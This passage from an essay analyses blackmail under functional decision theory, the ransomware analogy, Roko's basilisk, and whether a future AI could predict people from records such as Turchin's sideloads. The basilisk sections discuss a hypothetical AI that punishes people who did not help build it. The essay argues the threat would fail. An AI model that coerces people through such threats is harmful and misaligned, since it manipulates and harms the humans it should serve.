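Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed the paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that all this is beside the point for someone already being blackmailed. Schwarz imagines a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the situation will never come up again, so refusing can't build a useful reputation. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may seldom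 get blackmailed, but this person can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a starker example of the harm that refusing can bring. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note explaining that she put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would not have put a bomb in it. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because someone who would take it almost never finds a bomb there and saves $100. MacAskill objects that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one.

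Defenders of FDT answer that the critics are looking only at the rare case where the policy fails. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recasts the bomb problem as a ransomware attack. A gang predicts whether each company will pay and attacks only those that will, because attacking a company that refuses costs the gang money. A company that never pays is attacked only when the gang makes a mistake, which happens once in a trillion trillion times. The company then loses its data, but the same policy has protected it every other time.

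The essay concludes that the critics are judging a decision and the defenders a policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which is right. That seems fair. Refusing can be the best policy even if paying is the best choice once the policy has failed to deter a threat. But someone who plans to pay in those cases doesn't have a policy of refusing, and a good enough predictor would notice that.

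The blackmailer needs to know what this target will do, not which decision theory is correct, and he may refuse without having any theory. Schwarz points out that a proud person who would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit also gets the benefits of refusing. The people who destroyed their own earnings in the power-to-take game may have felt something similar. A blackmailer would probably learn more from evidence that the target is vengeful than from his views on decision theory.

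### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument about blackmail by a future AI on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko imagined a powerful and otherwise benevolent AI that would want people in the past to have done more to bring it about. It might punish those who had known about it and not helped, because people who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to help. In Roko's version, the AI might demand all of their disposable income. Roko presented this as a reason never to build that kind of AI.

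Only people who had thought about the AI could foresee the punishment, so reading the argument seemed to put the reader in danger. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. According to LessWrong's page on the basilisk, Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made the argument famous. Most of the site's users who commented had rejected the argument, but many outsiders took the ban as a sign that the users believed it.

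In Roko's basilisk, nobody delivers the threat. The target has to work it out and decide whether to give in before the AI that would punish them exists. The threat can succeed only if the AI would have a reason to carry out the punishment, people know that it would, and the AI can tell who would have given in.

### Why punish anyone afterwards?

By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not helped. Punishing those who didn't help uses resources and can't change what they did. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore not punish them.

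Roko relied on Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, which resembles FDT. An AI using this theory might reason that if its procedure produces "punish", anyone who had worked out that procedure in advance would have expected punishment and might have helped. Here the blackmailer uses the same reasoning that leads the target to refuse the letter's demand.

If people would ignore the threat, the AI gains nothing by being the kind that punishes. In 2010, Yudkowsky advised people to accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore all attempts at blackmail, although he admitted that nobody had yet formally proved that this would work.

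### What people could know about the AI

Yudkowsky later also pointed out that the AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it then didn't carry it out. It has a reason to punish only if people in the past could tell an AI that would really do it from one that wouldn't. In the clearest version of Roko's argument, the target knows the AI's source code exactly. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could see, "literally nobody on Earth" had the necessary knowledge, even if they tried to get themselves blackmailed.

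This is probably the strongest objection to the basilisk. If people are only guessing what the AI will do, their guesses will be the same whether or not it eventually punishes anyone, so it gains nothing by punishing. A defender could reply that people can do better than guess, even without the source code, by reasoning about what any sufficiently intelligent AI would do, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves it will make. But the chess player can be sure because every strong chess program tries to win, and it is far from clear that every powerful AI would punish people for the past.

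Some people feel that they should help just in case, because the punishment would be so terrible. Pascal's wager similarly argues that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Under the earlier condition for yielding, (q − r) × H > Y, a huge harm H can outweigh any loss Y from yielding if q, the chance of the harm after refusing, is even slightly larger than r, its chance after yielding. But some other AI might punish the people who helped to build the first one, as other users suggested in reply to Roko, so someone who knows nothing about which AI will exist has no reason to think that q is larger than r.

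### What the AI could know about people

An AI could punish everyone who had heard the argument and done nothing. It would only need to find out what each person had known and done, without predicting anyone's response. But it would punish many people whom the threat could never have persuaded. To threaten only those who would give in, as the mechanical blackmailer does, it would have to know how each person would have responded if they had been certain of punishment. Hardly anyone has ever been certain of that, so records of people's behavior contain almost no direct evidence.

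Many of the relevant records will also be missing. People delete messages, throw away letters and never write down most of what they think. Some physical traces of a person's life leave the Earth as light and heat, and nothing can travel fast enough to catch them. A more intelligent AI could make better use of the remaining evidence, but it could not recover what is missing. Like the models in the Fragile Families Challenge, it could not tell apart people whose records look identical.

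### Sideloads

Alexey Turchin, who has written about digital immortality for years, has tried to reconstruct people from such records. He calls the results sideloads, after a procedure in Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. A sideload is a language model with a very long prompt about one person, who usually corrects it as the work goes on. Turchin starts the prompt with the facts that best predict everyday behaviour, then adds memories and samples of the person's writing.

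He first made a sideload of himself. By the summer of 2024 his material included about 300,000 tokens of facts (a token is a word or part of one) and another 800,000 of memories, mostly from 15 years of diaries. His own impression was that the sideload got about 70% of facts right, captured about 20% of his "vibe" and had almost none of his original insights. He also knew which questions he was likely to ask and had already written down many of the answers.

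The sideload portrayed Turchin as more aggressive and vulgar than he considers himself to be, probably because the model associated these traits with men of his age and nationality. When questions became difficult, it tended to answer like an ordinary AI assistant. A blackmailer who used it to predict whether Turchin would give in might get an answer based on a stereotype or on how an assistant would respond.

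In January 2026 Turchin started modelling a friend, a Russian researcher who had died in 2022. The friend's mother agreed to the project and supplied memories, photographs and recordings. The material came to about 4,000 pages, or three million tokens, including 2,000 pages of private messages and 1,300 pages of scientific writing. The friend had never kept a diary. The system takes more than 25 steps to produce a full reply, and it updates its memory after every conversation.

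One close friend found that the sideload conveyed the man's style, slang and interests very accurately. It also forgets things, keeps returning to his unfinished doctorate and needs someone to correct its errors every day. Turchin's post reports how many conversations and pictures the sideload has produced, but he has published no test of whether it can predict what the man would have said or done.

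Turchin could run such a test fairly easily by holding back a tenth of the private messages, having the sideload write the man's replies, and checking whether people who knew him could pick out the real ones. To test decisions, he could find messages asking the man for money or a favour and have the sideload predict whether he agreed. The sideload should also be compared with a model given only the man's age, job and nationality, because the digital twins of living Americans, built from 500 answers each, were hardly more accurate than twins built from demographic facts.

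A program also invents part of the sideload's behaviour, choosing the man's moods and bodily complaints partly at random, with rules to prevent repetition. This makes the conversation livelier but does not recover his mood on any actual day. If his answer to a threat would have depended on his mood, the sideload's answer would depend partly on chance.

### Small differences and the copying of brains

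Even a much better reconstruction might go wrong, because small errors can grow. If some difference between a person and the model doubles at every step, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity being measured after 30 steps, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ten steps.

Nobody knows how far brains magnify small differences in this way. For many decisions it wouldn't matter, because someone who would refuse a demand in any mood and at any hour is easy to predict. Results from the power-to-take game suggested that people who are almost evenly torn are hard to predict.

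In a 2013 essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether anyone could copy the relevant state of a living brain without destroying it. No procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. People can still copy computer files, because the ones and zeros in a file stay the same when a few atoms move. A brain may be similar, with everything important contained in the connections between its cells and the strength of those connections. But if chance events in single molecules can affect whether a cell fires, and a few cells can change a decision, then a copy of the connections will sometimes decide differently from the original. Aaronson left open which possibility is closer to the truth.

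Even if molecular events tip some decisions, prediction might remain possible. If those events are random like dice rolls, a predictor could correctly give someone a 70% chance of yielding, and the break-even formula requires only a probability. Aaronson also considered a more speculative possibility, that some of these events trace back to quantum states left over from the early universe, for which nobody could justify even a probability. So far there is no evidence that human decisions depend on such states.

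None of this limits a predictor that needs only an approximation. The ransomware researchers could learn a lot from a company's backups about whether it would pay, without examining anyone's brain.

### One answer instead of a whole mind

A threatener only needs to know whether the target will yield, which can take far less information than a full simulation would. Schwarz's blackmailer hardly needs a profile, because nearly everyone would pay $1 to avoid ruin.

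Responses to Roko's basilisk are easy to predict for the opposite reason. It demands an enormous sacrifice to avoid a punishment that few people believe in. Roko mentioned one person who had terrible nightmares about the idea, but most people who discussed it on LessWrong rejected it. A future AI wouldn't need to reconstruct anyone's mind to predict correctly that nearly everyone would refuse. That prediction would give it a reason not to make the threat.

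The AI would need more detail only about the few people who came close to giving in. Small differences are most likely to change these people's decisions, so missing information matters most for them.

### Threats against a type of person

The AI might only need to know what type of person it is threatening. In discussing a related puzzle, MacAskill observes that if Scottish and English people tend to choose differently, a predictor could do better than chance by knowing only which of the two someone is. A blackmailer could likewise learn that a certain type of person usually pays, and threaten everyone of that type.

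A target's own decision then has almost no effect on whether he receives a threat. In the earlier notation, a and b are equal, because she threatens payers and refusers of his type alike. If he would lose less by paying than by suffering the harm, refusing can't be the better policy, and he should pay even under FDT. Even if Scots receive fewer threats because they refuse more often, an Englishman can't lower his own chance of being threatened by refusing, because he would still be English.

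MacAskill objects that a long series of small steps connects a predictor who knows only your nationality to one who simulates your whole mind, and that under FDT the right decision must suddenly flip at one of them. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts the flip and argues that it comes where your decision begins to make a useful difference to the prediction. With the condition b < a/1,000, the flip is no stranger than the point at which a purchase stops being worth its price. But applying the condition requires knowing how much of the difference between a and b is due to the decision itself. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT doesn't settle this when the predictor's procedure is merely similar to yours. The objection applies to every realistic predictor, including digital twins, which don't decide by the same procedure as the people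 they imitate.

A single refusal can still matter if the threatener has a lot to lose. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer threatens 1,000 people of the same type. If 999 pay and one refuses, she collects $999,000 and loses $1,000,000. If she had known that even one of them would refuse, she would have left all 1,000 alone. By contrast, a ransomware gang that breaks even when 6% of victims pay would give up only if it expected more than 940 refusals out of 1,000.

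An AI could threaten a whole type, such as everyone who read LessWrong in 2010, but the threat gives a reader a reason to help only if helping would spare them. If the AI later punished the entire type for what most of its members had done, a reader who helped would suffer along with the rest. In the condition for yielding, q would then equal r, and no harm H, however great, would make it worth giving up anything. For the threat to work, the AI would have to find out what each reader had done before choosing whom to punish, and for many of them those records may no longer exist.
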